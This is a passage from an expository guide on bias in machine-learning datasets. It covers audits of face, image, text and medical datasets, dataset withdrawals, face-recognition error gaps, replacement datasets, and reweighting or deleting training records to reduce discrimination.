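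CelebA is skewed towards women, since its labels mark only about 42% of the images as male. Kärkkäinen and Joo describe their CelebA network as leaning towards "female" in one set of results and towards "male" in another, so the gender imbalance in the images was a poor guide to the network's errors. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (August 2026), a study of how people judge faces, still used 163,456 CelebA images for training, while noting that the dataset's makers had not tried to balance it.

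### Objects, text and medical records

ImageNet and Open Images, two large image datasets for object recognition, are skewed towards the United States. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues traced 45% of ImageNet's images and 32% of Open Images' to that country in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). Models trained on these datasets recognised bridegrooms more readily in American and Australian photographs than in Pakistani and Ethiopian ones. Bridegrooms have the same label in each country but look different, so the models do worse on countries with few training images.

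ImageNet's person categories had a separate fault, because its makers took them from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 2,832 of these categories and classed 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Most of the others named things that a photograph can't show, such as a person's beliefs, and only 158 were both safe and visible. Adding more varied photographs to the other categories would not have helped, because their labels had no visible basis. ImageNet has since withdrawn most of them.

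A text dataset can be skewed in who wrote it, whom it describes or what it associates with those people. WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's US users were men. This is indirect evidence, since the users chose the pages but mostly did not write them. Wikipedia's skew is easier to measure. Women in Red, a group of volunteer editors, found that about 15% of biographies on English Wikipedia were of women in 2014, and the share had reached about 20% a decade later. Some of the gap comes from editors' choices and some from the fact that fewer women have held the positions that make people famous, so it is unclear what the share should be.

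Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found prejudice about names in word vectors, or embeddings, trained on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) used vectors trained on Google News to generate analogies between "he" and "she". For 29 of the top 150, at least half of the crowdworkers who judged the analogy considered it a stereotype. News text is edited, so editing alone evidently doesn't remove such associations.

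In medical data, a group's percentage share is by itself a poor guide to how much an imbalance matters. Women account for 41% of the images in CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, according to *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin photographs, has 7,755 images of the two lightest skin types and 2,168 of the two darkest (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021). However, in Ceccon and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays and skin photographs, removing most of the disadvantaged group made little difference.

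Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) found in *Clinical Use of Current Polygenic Risk Scores May Exacerbate Health Disparities* that 79% of participants in genome-wide studies were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. Scores that predict traits from DNA were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African descent than for people of European descent. These scores mostly use genetic markers near the variants that affect a trait, and the link between marker and variant differs between populations.

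### From the data to the model

Most entries in the table pair a skew in the data with a plausible effect, without measuring how closely the effect follows the skew. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement so far. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images from Common Crawl. It has no demographic labels, so earlier researchers could examine only small parts of it or rely on the captions.

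Girrbach and colleagues ran a program that draws a box around each person in an image. After discarding boxes too small to judge, they had 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. Three AI models then labelled a sample of three million boxes by apparent gender. The researchers trained a faster classifier on the boxes on which the models agreed, and it labelled the rest. It matched the agreed labels 97.2% of the time. They labelled apparent race or ethnicity in a similar way, with 87.4% accuracy.

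The racial labels are less reliable than that figure suggests. When two people labelled 648 images, their agreement with each other was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average agreement with the classifier was 0.638. The classifier is thus about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree on this task. All the labels describe how someone looks in a picture, which may differ from how that person identifies, and the gender labels have no non-binary category.

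Some 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% showed people who appeared White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and more than half gave no clear sign of race. Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words about crime. For each group they calculated

Δ = (share among images with crime words ÷ share in the whole dataset) − 1

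People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected (+206%). The difference was +57% for men, +51% for Black people and −22% for both White and East Asian people. Captions were also most often negative in tone for images of people perceived as Middle Eastern.

The captions counted here don't necessarily call anyone a criminal. The word list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "terrorist", which could appear in the caption of a picture of a lawyer, a police officer or a victim. A model trained to match captions to pictures may still learn the link.

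To test what models do learn, the researchers compared data and models word by word, using more than 2,000 nouns and adjectives for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, the skew in the data was the share of women among captioned images that showed only women or only men. They looked for the same skew in two kinds of model. CLIP models convert images and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. For these, the bias of a word c was

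d(c) = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, so for this model they requested up to 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women.

The researchers then fitted a straight line from the skew in the data to the bias in the model. In the main comparison, the line explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which photographs they tested it with. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 64% and 63%. These versions were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, which the researchers assumed to be similar to the data they had measured. They summarize the results by saying that direct co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias.

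The 60–70% figure measures how well the data predict differences between words, meaning which words lean towards men or women and by how much relative to one another. If a model doubled every skew in its data, the line would fit perfectly and the figure would be 100%, despite severe bias amplification. No one retrained a model on altered data, either. For both reasons, a developer who balances every word can't expect to remove 60–70% of the bias.

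Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect links, where a word seldom appears beside pictures of women but often appears beside another word that commonly accompanies them. How a developer samples the data and trains the model could also strengthen or weaken a skew, but Girrbach and colleagues say that testing this would require training CLIP from scratch. Fitting curves instead of straight lines explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation. Part of the remainder is probably measurement error, since changing the probe photographs alone moved CLIP's figure by up to 14 points.

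The figure could also be too high, because one of the AI models that labelled gender in the data also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures, and any mistakes it made in both would make the data and Stable Diffusion look more alike. This effect is probably small, since such models agree closely with people about apparent gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. The crime-word counts are therefore strong evidence about the dataset but much weaker evidence about how models treat Middle Eastern or Black people.

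### Does a larger dataset help?

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on a version with two billion samples. They showed each model 597 standardised portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts and had it choose the best of eight captions, which included "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals.

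The effect depended on the size of the model. In the largest design, the share of men labelled "criminal" rose with the larger dataset from 12% to 77% for Black men, from 2% to 71% for Latino men and from 8% to 61% for White men. In the two smaller designs, the label became less common on average, and in one of them it fell from 99% to 80% for Black men and from 98% to 51% for Latino men.

In the largest design, "suspicious person" fell for Black and Latino men by about as much as "criminal" rose, so one insulting label mostly replaced another. For White women, by contrast, "human being" became 56 points less common. Birhane and colleagues warn that the models are brittle and that different captions or another word for "human being" could reverse the results. LAION's makers had also loosened their rule for how well a caption must match its image, so dataset size was not the only thing that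 changed. The study gives good reason to doubt that scale cures bias, but it can't show that scale generally makes bias worse. Ding and colleagues likewise found that more census records did not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups.

### Reading the register

Whether a skew matters depends on how the dataset is used. The share of American images in ImageNet is too high for an app used worldwide, but a company that sorts photographs of American kitchens might want it higher. Re-arrest is a poor label for deciding who is dangerous, but it is the right one for a jail that needs to forecast how many people the police will bring in. Before rejecting a listed dataset, a developer should check whether the system will be used on the people or things the dataset lacks, and whether the label measures what the system is meant to predict.

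Papers that name the same dataset may also have used different versions of it. A paper on "German Credit" may have used either of its two code tables. LAION distributes links rather than images, so the dataset shrinks as pages disappear. Girrbach and colleagues' copy, collected in September 2022, was already missing about 9% of the original.

A dataset may be missing from these lists only because nobody has audited it. Fabris and colleagues found that more than 100 of the 226 datasets in their survey had been used only once, and critics concentrate on the famous ones. Coverage is also uneven by country, since nearly 60% of the datasets that Simson and colleagues collected come from the United States. To check a set of images, a developer can start with REVISE, a free tool by Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky that reports which objects, people and places are over- or under-represented and how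 they appear together. It relies on labels, so it will miss a skew in any attribute that the dataset doesn't record.

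## Refusing a dataset and finding or building another

Refusing a whole dataset makes sense when neither collecting more records nor reweighting the existing ones would repair it. More records don't help if the label measures the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. Reweighting can't fix a dataset whose subjects never agreed to be in it, or one that nobody can inspect.

### Withdrawn image collections

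Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for nouns from WordNet and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among the labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word. The creators took the collection offline at the end of June 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies. They explained in a statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), that people often can't tell what such small pictures show, so even checking all of them by hand would not guarantee the removal of every offensive image. Deleting the offensive labels would have been easy, but it would have left the pictures under every other label unchecked.

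Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for training face recognition, and the main complaint against it was about consent rather than bias. According to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, it held more than 10 million web images of nearly 100,000 people, and Microsoft had not asked any of them for consent. Many were not celebrities. Microsoft removed the dataset in April 2019 and told the Financial Times that the "research challenge is over". Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that the dataset's website gave no reason for the removal.

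ImageNet's makers pruned their dataset and kept the rest. In January 2019 they stopped downloads of the full version while they reviewed its 2,832 categories of people. Yang and colleagues had twelve graduate students flag offensive and sensitive categories. They also paid crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily people could picture each of the 2,394 categories not flagged as offensive. The median rating was only 2.36. Categories that are hard to picture tend to end up with misleading photographs. The photographs for "Bahamian", for example, mostly showed people in traditional costume, because search engines return the most distinctive images and annotators agree most readily on them.

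In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset, which left 130. The removal did not affect the 1,000-category version that most researchers use, where the only categories of people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. It therefore protects anyone who trains a classifier of people on the full dataset, but did little for the much larger number of models that start from the smaller version.

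### Copies, derivatives and pretrained models

Withdrawing a dataset stops only the official downloads. Duke University's researchers withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people walking around campus, in April 2019, and later apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or LFW. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, which suggests about 365 and 270 uses that year. Some of those projects had probably begun before the withdrawals, but the count misses unknown derivatives and companies' unpublished uses.

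All but one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC involved a derivative, meaning a new dataset made from the original. Derivatives can outlast their source because their makers have to withdraw them separately. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image benchmarks, come from Tiny Images and stayed in use after it went offline. Even fairness research depends on withdrawn data, since Racial Faces in the Wild, a common test of racial bias, is a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M.

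Pretrained models are even harder to recall. A model stores what it learned as numerical weights, and deleting the images doesn't change them. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three repeated the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research. A company that builds on one of these models relies on the dataset even if it never downloaded it.

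Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard procedure for withdrawing datasets. The creators would publish their reasons, a timetable and a way to appeal. They would also contact known users and list the derivatives that should also be withdrawn. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier and an entry in a central register, and conferences could reject papers that use withdrawn data. Researchers could still apply for access to a sealed copy to study the dataset's effects.

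The plan depends on voluntary cooperation, and dataset management was poor to begin with. None of the 38 datasets whose management Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier. In *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues were still unsure whether the field has consistent practices. Regulators can compel companies to act. When the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Ever, a photo-storage company that had misled customers about face recognition, it made the company delete both the photographs and the models trained on them.

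### Face analysis after *Gender Shades*

Commercial face analysis is the best-known case in which error gaps shrank after developers changed their data. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies. The table shows how often each program got a person's sex wrong.

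| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

These figures prove that the large gaps were avoidable, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from new data. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and no company published a test in which only the data changed. The first audit seems to have prompted the companies it covered to act, given the contrast with Amazon and Kairos, though Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for those two. The companies in the first audit also knew what kind of photographs to expect, so part of their gain may not extend to other faces. The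 FairFace experiment is better evidence that the data matter.

In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would drop the task itself and stop offering software that infers gender from a face, which removes this error for everyone.

Large differences remain in face recognition, which identifies people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Algorithms developed in Asia often had no such gap between Asian and white faces, perhaps because their developers trained them on more Asian faces. The Home Office later published tests of the software British police use to search custody photographs. At a low matching threshold, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white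 people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

### Equal shares and equal accuracy

If scarcity causes these errors, an equal racial mix seems the natural target. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested that idea on a dataset that sorts faces into four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They drew 89 training sets of 5,000 people with 18 images each and varied only the mix of groups. Each resulting network then had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They defined bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies:

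V = ¼ Σ (a₉ − ā)², where a₉ is the accuracy for group g and ā is the average of the four

Different unequal mixes gave the highest accuracy and the least bias. A set that was 75% African and 25% Caucasian had the highest average accuracy, and one that was 25% African and 75% Asian had the lowest variance. Even a small shift from the equal mix, to 30% African and 23.3% of each other group, lowered the variance and left the average accuracy at 75%.

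These results don't establish a mix that others should copy. Variance in accuracy between groups can be lower even when every group is worse off. A network that is right 70% of the time for every group has a variance of zero, while one with accuracies of 74%, 76%, 78% and 80% has a variance of 5. The equal mix was also compared with 88 others, and the best of those could have beaten it partly by luck. The Asian and Indian faces also filled more of the picture in the training images than in the test images, which may have made them less useful for training. Still, sets containing African faces did well often enough to cast doubt on equal shares as a target. The success of FairFace doesn't contradict this, because Kärkkäinen and Joo compared it with heavily skewed collections and not with mildly uneven ones.

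Scarcity can matter more for faces than in the tabular tests by Ceccon and colleagues. In a table, someone has already chosen the features, and a year of schooling predicts income in roughly the same way for women and men. A face-recognition network has to learn which details tell people apart. If it is trained mostly on white faces, it can succeed by using details that vary among white people, and it may then confuse people who differ in other ways. The labels are also less open to prejudice, since the name attached to a photograph is a matter of fact, unlike a manager's rating. Fewer labels are therefore wrong, and scarcity accounts for more of the remaining error.

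This explanation doesn't apply to all images, because removing most of a group's images made little difference for chest X-rays. Lungs probably vary less between groups than faces do. A group also doesn't always benefit most from its own images. Gwilliam and colleagues found that networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better than networks trained only on Asian faces did.

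### Replacement datasets

A replacement dataset usually fixes one fault of the old one and keeps others. FairFace corrected the racial imbalance of earlier face collections, but its photographs come from Flickr users who had chosen a permissive licence, and most of the people pictured had not been asked for permission. Crowdworkers assigned the race labels by appearance.

Ding and colleagues built Folktables to replace the Adult dataset. It draws on the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, and has about 1.66 million records for its income task in 2018 alone, compared with 48,842 in Adult. Users can choose the income cutoff, the year and the state. Ding and colleagues found that a model trained on data from one state could have quite different gaps between groups when used in another. Women earn less than men in the Folktables data, as they do in Adult.

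Sony AI's main concern was consent when it built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which *Nature* published in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, agreed to this use of their photographs, described their own ancestry and can withdraw. Sony intended FHIBE for evaluating models, so researchers can use it to detect a faulty training set but not to replace one. It averages about 24 people per country, too few to train a face recogniser or even to measure its error rate in a single country.

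Synthetic faces could make up for a shortage of real ones. Bae and colleagues (2023) used computer graphics to render more than a million faces for *DigiFace-1M*, and a network trained on them was 96.17% accurate on LFW. After further training on a set of real faces small enough to collect with consent, it was nearly as accurate as networks trained on millions of real faces. The faces in LFW are mostly white and male, so these results don't show that the network works equally well for everyone.

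*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena et al., 2024) reports that adding generated X-rays, tissue slides and skin photographs to real ones narrowed some gaps in classifier performance between groups. But the generator was trained on images of real patients, so if a disease looks different on dark skin and those images include few such cases, the generated pictures may be wrong.

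Replacing one web collection with another can move bias from one attribute to another. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on 400 million private image–caption pairs, with models of the same sizes trained on LAION-400M. The study tested the models on portraits from FairFace and photographs from PATA, which include more background scenery, and recorded which groups received labels suggesting crime, coldness or weakness. It measured skew as the relative gap between two groups, so if a model labels 12% of one group as criminal and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5. The table averages the skew scores over the three kinds of label.

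| Photographs and model | Gender skew, OpenAI data | Gender skew, LAION | Racial skew, OpenAI data | Racial skew, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, smaller model | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| FairFace, larger model | 0.19 | 1.12 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| PATA, smaller model | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| PATA, larger model | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The paper's abstract states that LAION reduced gender skew and raised racial skew. In the detailed results, however, LAION had higher gender skew in three of the four comparisons and lower racial skew in three. The skew measure is also unstable for rare labels. Rates of 3% and 1% give a skew of 2, while rates of 25% and 20% give only 0.25 despite the wider gap in percentage points. It is therefore unclear whether LAION traded gender skew for racial skew or the reverse, but the results give developers a reason to test a replacement dataset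 on every attribute that matters, not only the one that prompted the switch.

### Consent, money and copyright

Efforts to include under-represented people in a dataset can harm them and give them little in return. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr photographs with facial measurements, to help make face recognition fairer. IBM hadn't asked the people pictured, and some of them sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. Luccioni and colleagues warn that later users of such a dataset may also be liable, even if they don't know about the problem. Later in 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors gathering face scans for Google, also to improve representation, had targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards.

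Part of the temptation to cut corners is cost. Suppose a developer wants to measure an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of people needed from each group is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample would need about 9,100 people to include 456 of its members. Recruiting directly from the group is far cheaper, provided the developer pays properly and explains how the data will be used. Training data cost even more. ImageNet's makers needed over 50,000 crowdworkers to sort 160 million candidate images.

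Taking more pictures of the same people may save money. When Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 images to one group's training data, accuracy nearly always rose more if the images showed people already in the dataset than if they showed new people. Their starting set had only ten images per person, so the advantage might disappear in a set with more images of each person.

*How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), by the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, argues that fear of copyright lawsuits leads developers to use data that is easy to obtain and legally safe, but often biased. Her examples include the e-mails that US regulators released from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and books old enough to be out of copyright, which carry the prejudices of their time. She argues that treating training as fair use, an exception in US copyright law, would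 let developers choose more representative works.

The legal risk remains. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Levendowski's remedy would also widen the choice of data without ensuring that developers choose well. LAION's makers collected captioned images from across the web, and the dataset was still badly skewed. Fair use also does not address consent, since the person in a photograph often does not own its copyright.

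### Choosing a dataset

A datasheet can answer many of the questions a developer should ask about a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes that creators document why they made a dataset, whom it covers, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. It acknowledges that creators can't foresee every use, and that finding a bias often requires demographic labels that privacy rules keep them from holding. Datasheets also take time to write and go out of date. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) therefore advises users to look for consent problems that have arisen since a dataset's release or that their own new use creates.

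- Write down what the system will predict and for whom. If the label measures something else, refuse the dataset or replace the label.
- Read the datasheet. If there is none, ask the creators how they chose the people and the labels, and treat an unanswered question as a risk.
- Search for audits and withdrawal notices under the dataset's name, the names of its sources and the names of any pretrained models.
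- Check that the licence and the subjects' consent cover the intended use, including the sale of models trained on the data.
- Before paying for a large replacement, collect a small, well-labelled test set that includes enough people from each group.
- Train the same model on the old and new data, and compare error rates for each group on that test set.
- If you refuse the dataset, record the reason and the exact version, and retire any models already trained on it.

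## Deleting or reweighting individual records

A developer who keeps a dataset can still choose which records the model learns from and how much each one counts. In the hiring firm's 1,000 records, managers hired 50% of group A and 25% of group B. The firm can equalise these rates by deleting records of people the managers hired from A, people they rejected from B, or some of both.

### Equal rates in the records

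If the firm deletes 200 hired members of A, chosen at random, A's rate falls to 100 in 400, or 25%, the same as B's. If it deletes 200 rejected members of B instead, B's rate rises to 100 in 200, or 50%. To keep the overall rate of 40%, it has to delete 100 hired members of A and 150 rejected members of B, a quarter of its data.

Reweighting gives the same result without deleting anyone. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

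w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. Group A makes up 60% of the records, and 40% of all the records are of people who were hired, so hired members of A would make up 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the records. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. The weights are 1.2 for rejected members of A, 1.6 for hired members of B and 0.8 for rejected members of B. After weighting, 240 out of 600 in A and 160 out of 400 in B are hired, which is 40% in both groups.

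The free toolkit AIF360 includes this reweighting method. To calculate the weights, the firm has to know the group of each person in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input. Whether the firm may lawfully use the weights is a separate question.

For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data to match the weighted totals. The firm would drop 60 hired members of A and 60 rejected members of B, and duplicate 60 rejected members of A and 60 hired members of B. It could choose these records at random or start with borderline cases, such as the hired members of A whom a preliminary model scores lowest. Kamiran and Calders call the second option preferential sampling. In their tests on unmodified records, it reduced the selection-rate gap effectively with little loss of accuracy.

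Reweighting works poorly when a category is very small. If the firm had hired only ten people from B, each would get a weight of 12.4, and the model would learn what a successful member of B looks like from ten people counted as 124. The problem gets worse with several attributes, because each combination of sex, race and outcome is a separate category. The uniform-bias method that AIhub describes calculates how many records of each kind to add or remove while keeping the overall mix of labels. For the COMPAS data, with three risk levels and both sex and race, exact equality required more than 182,000 new records. An approximation came close with about 11,600, which is still more than the original dataset contains.

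Equal rates in the records don't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. The earlier comparison of the two histories assumed that the model would select 40% of each group. Suppose a model can tell exactly who is qualified and can infer each person's group from proxies. If the labels are wrong, the managers hired all 300 qualified people in A but only 100 of the 200 in B. The model's score for a qualified member of B is then the share of qualified members of B who count as hired in the altered records.

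| Change to the records | Hired in A | Hired in B | Records deleted | Score of a qualified member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Delete 200 hired in A | 100 of 400 | 100 of 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Delete 200 rejected in B | 300 of 600 | 100 of 200 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Delete 100 hired in A and 150 rejected in B | 200 of 500 | 100 of 250 | 250 | 0.67 |
| Reweight | 240 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 0 | 0.67 |

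Deleting people from A makes the recorded rates equal but doesn't help qualified people in B. Deleting rejected members of B does help, because a third of them have wrong labels. With a cutoff of 0.6, the last three changes get every qualified person selected. But if the firm has 400 jobs and fills them from the top of the ranking, it still takes all 300 qualified people in A first, because they score 1 in every row. B gets the remaining 100 jobs, as it did under the managers.

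Deleting or reweighting records changes a model's scores only where the features leave some doubt about the label. If they leave none and every label is right, qualified people score 1 and unqualified people score 0 in both groups, whatever the weights, so the groups' average scores still differ if their qualification rates do. Real features leave plenty of doubt, so these methods usually narrow the gap, but the firm can't tell by how much from its balanced records.

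Narrowing the gap usually lowers accuracy as measured against the original labels. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a model matches the records perfectly and must keep the same overall selection rate, closing a gap costs at least

2 × (share of A) × (share of B) × (size of the gap)

in accuracy. For the firm this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 12 percentage points, because the model has to turn down 60 people whom the managers hired from A and select 60 whom they rejected from B. If the managers were prejudiced, some of those 120 "errors" are corrections. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

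### When deletion beats weighting

Weighting keeps all the data, but it can fail with a large neural network, which can often fit every training record perfectly. Training reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error on each record. When the loss on a record is close to zero, multiplying it by 1.6 instead of 0.8 makes almost no difference. Deletion still has an effect because the network is not trained on the deleted records.

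*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) tested deletion and reweighting on the CelebA face dataset. A large network trained on a balanced subset had an error rate of 15.1% on the group it classified least accurately. Reweighted networks did worse on that group when they were larger, so the fairest comparison is with a small one, which had a worst-group error rate of 25.6%. The two models' average error rates were nearly identical, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

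*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that reweighted models sometimes deteriorated during long training and needed strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every record exactly. Models trained on a balanced subset did not need it and trained faster. Small subsets may have been enough to solve these benchmarks only because the benchmarks were too easy.

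Discarding data can also help because a larger class contains more extreme cases. Suppose a model separates a class of 100 from a class of 10,000 by drawing a line halfway between their closest members, and both classes follow bell curves of the same width. The most extreme member lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations from the centre in the smaller class and about 3.9 in the larger. This shifts the line roughly 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class compared with classes of equal size, so the model misclassifies more of that class. Cutting the larger class to 100 removes the shift. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that deletion helps when the data follow a bell curve but makes no difference when they are spread evenly between fixed limits, since extra members then can't lie much further out.

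Deletion doesn't always work better than weighting. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) compared random deletion with weighting that draws equal numbers from each group for every training step. On one of four tasks, deletion was about four points more accurate for the worst-served group. On another it was seven points less accurate, and on the other two the methods were within a point of each other. A firm with 1,000 records and a simple model should probably use weights, because it can't spare the data and the model can't memorise them. Deletion is safer with a large network that passes over the same records many times, though a developer can easily try both.

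### Removing the records that do the most harm

Random deletion treats all records in a category alike, although some may contribute much more to discrimination than others. Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, try to find the records that contribute most. They illustrate their method with seven invented records of loan decisions, which include each applicant's income, wealth and race. In the second record, the bank refused a Black applicant with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it approved every white applicant with an income above 0.66.

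The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on all the records.
2. Generate pairs of imaginary applicants who have the same income and wealth but differ in race, and find the pairs for which the model makes different decisions. In the example there were 181 such pairs out of 700, or 26%.
3. In each of these pairs, assume that the model treated unfairly the person about whom it was less confident.
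4. Rank the training records by how much they influenced those decisions.
5. Delete records from the top of the ranking, retraining each time, until the share of unequal pairs stops falling.

The second record came first in the ranking, and deleting it left only one unequal pair out of 700.

The fourth step would be slow if the researchers had to retrain the model once for every record, so they estimate each record's effect with an influence function. If the training set has n records, deleting record z changes the loss on another case c by approximately

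(1/n) × ∇L(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction and strength of record z's influence on the model's parameters. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so H⁻¹ ∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would change if z were deleted. Multiplying this by ∇L(c) estimates the resulting change in the loss on case c. A negative result means that deleting z would reduce that loss.

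A high rank doesn't prove that a decision was unfair. The second-ranked record in the example was for a Black applicant with a high income whose loan the bank approved, a decision that seems fair. Deleting that record as well raised the share of unequal pairs from 0.14% to 16%. The method avoided this mistake only because it retrains and checks after every deletion.

Verma and colleagues ran eight experiments on six real datasets, including Adult, German Credit and a recidivism dataset. They trained 240 versions of each model with different settings. The table shows averages for the versions with the fewest unequal pairs.

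| Method | Unequal pairs | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4.7% | 81% | 21 points |
| Delete the column for sex or race | 0% | 85% | 13 points |
| Preferential sampling | 0.15% | 77% | 11 points |
| Targeted removal | 0% | 87% | 13 points |

Several features of the test favour targeted removal, which looks best in the results. Deleting the protected column guarantees a score of 0% on the first measure, because the two people in a pair then look identical to the model. In a second set of tests, where the pairs could also differ by up to 10% in their numerical features, 5.6% of pairs were unequal with no remedy, 1.2% after deleting the column and 0.65% after targeted removal. The gain over the simpler method was therefore small.

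The accuracy figures are harder to trust. Verma and colleagues measured accuracy only on test records that their own method had not flagged as unfair. They argue that a model should be judged only on fair decisions, which is reasonable if the method identifies those correctly. But on the recidivism data, their most accurate models were right 100% of the time, compared with 77% or less for models without a remedy. Nobody can predict re-arrest perfectly, so the method probably removed hard cases from the test along with unfair ones.

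The average selection-rate gap also hides some failures. The versions of targeted removal in the table widened the gap in three of the eight experiments, including German Credit, where it rose from 1.6 to 9.8 points. The method aims to treat similar people alike, which is a different goal from equalizing selection rates.

Jain and colleagues at MIT aim instead to raise accuracy for the group that a model serves worst. In one of their tasks, a model judges from a CelebA photograph whether someone is young or old. They chose the training photographs so that old men and young women outnumbered old women and young men by four to one. A model trained on these photographs tends to use signs of gender as clues to age and makes more mistakes about old women and young men.

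The D3M method uses datamodels, which are formulas that predict a model's output from the list of records in its training set. For each photograph in a separate validation set, a datamodel assigns a number τ to every training record. The sum of these numbers for the records used in training estimates how confidently the model will choose the right answer for that photograph. A negative τ therefore marks a training record that makes the right answer less likely.

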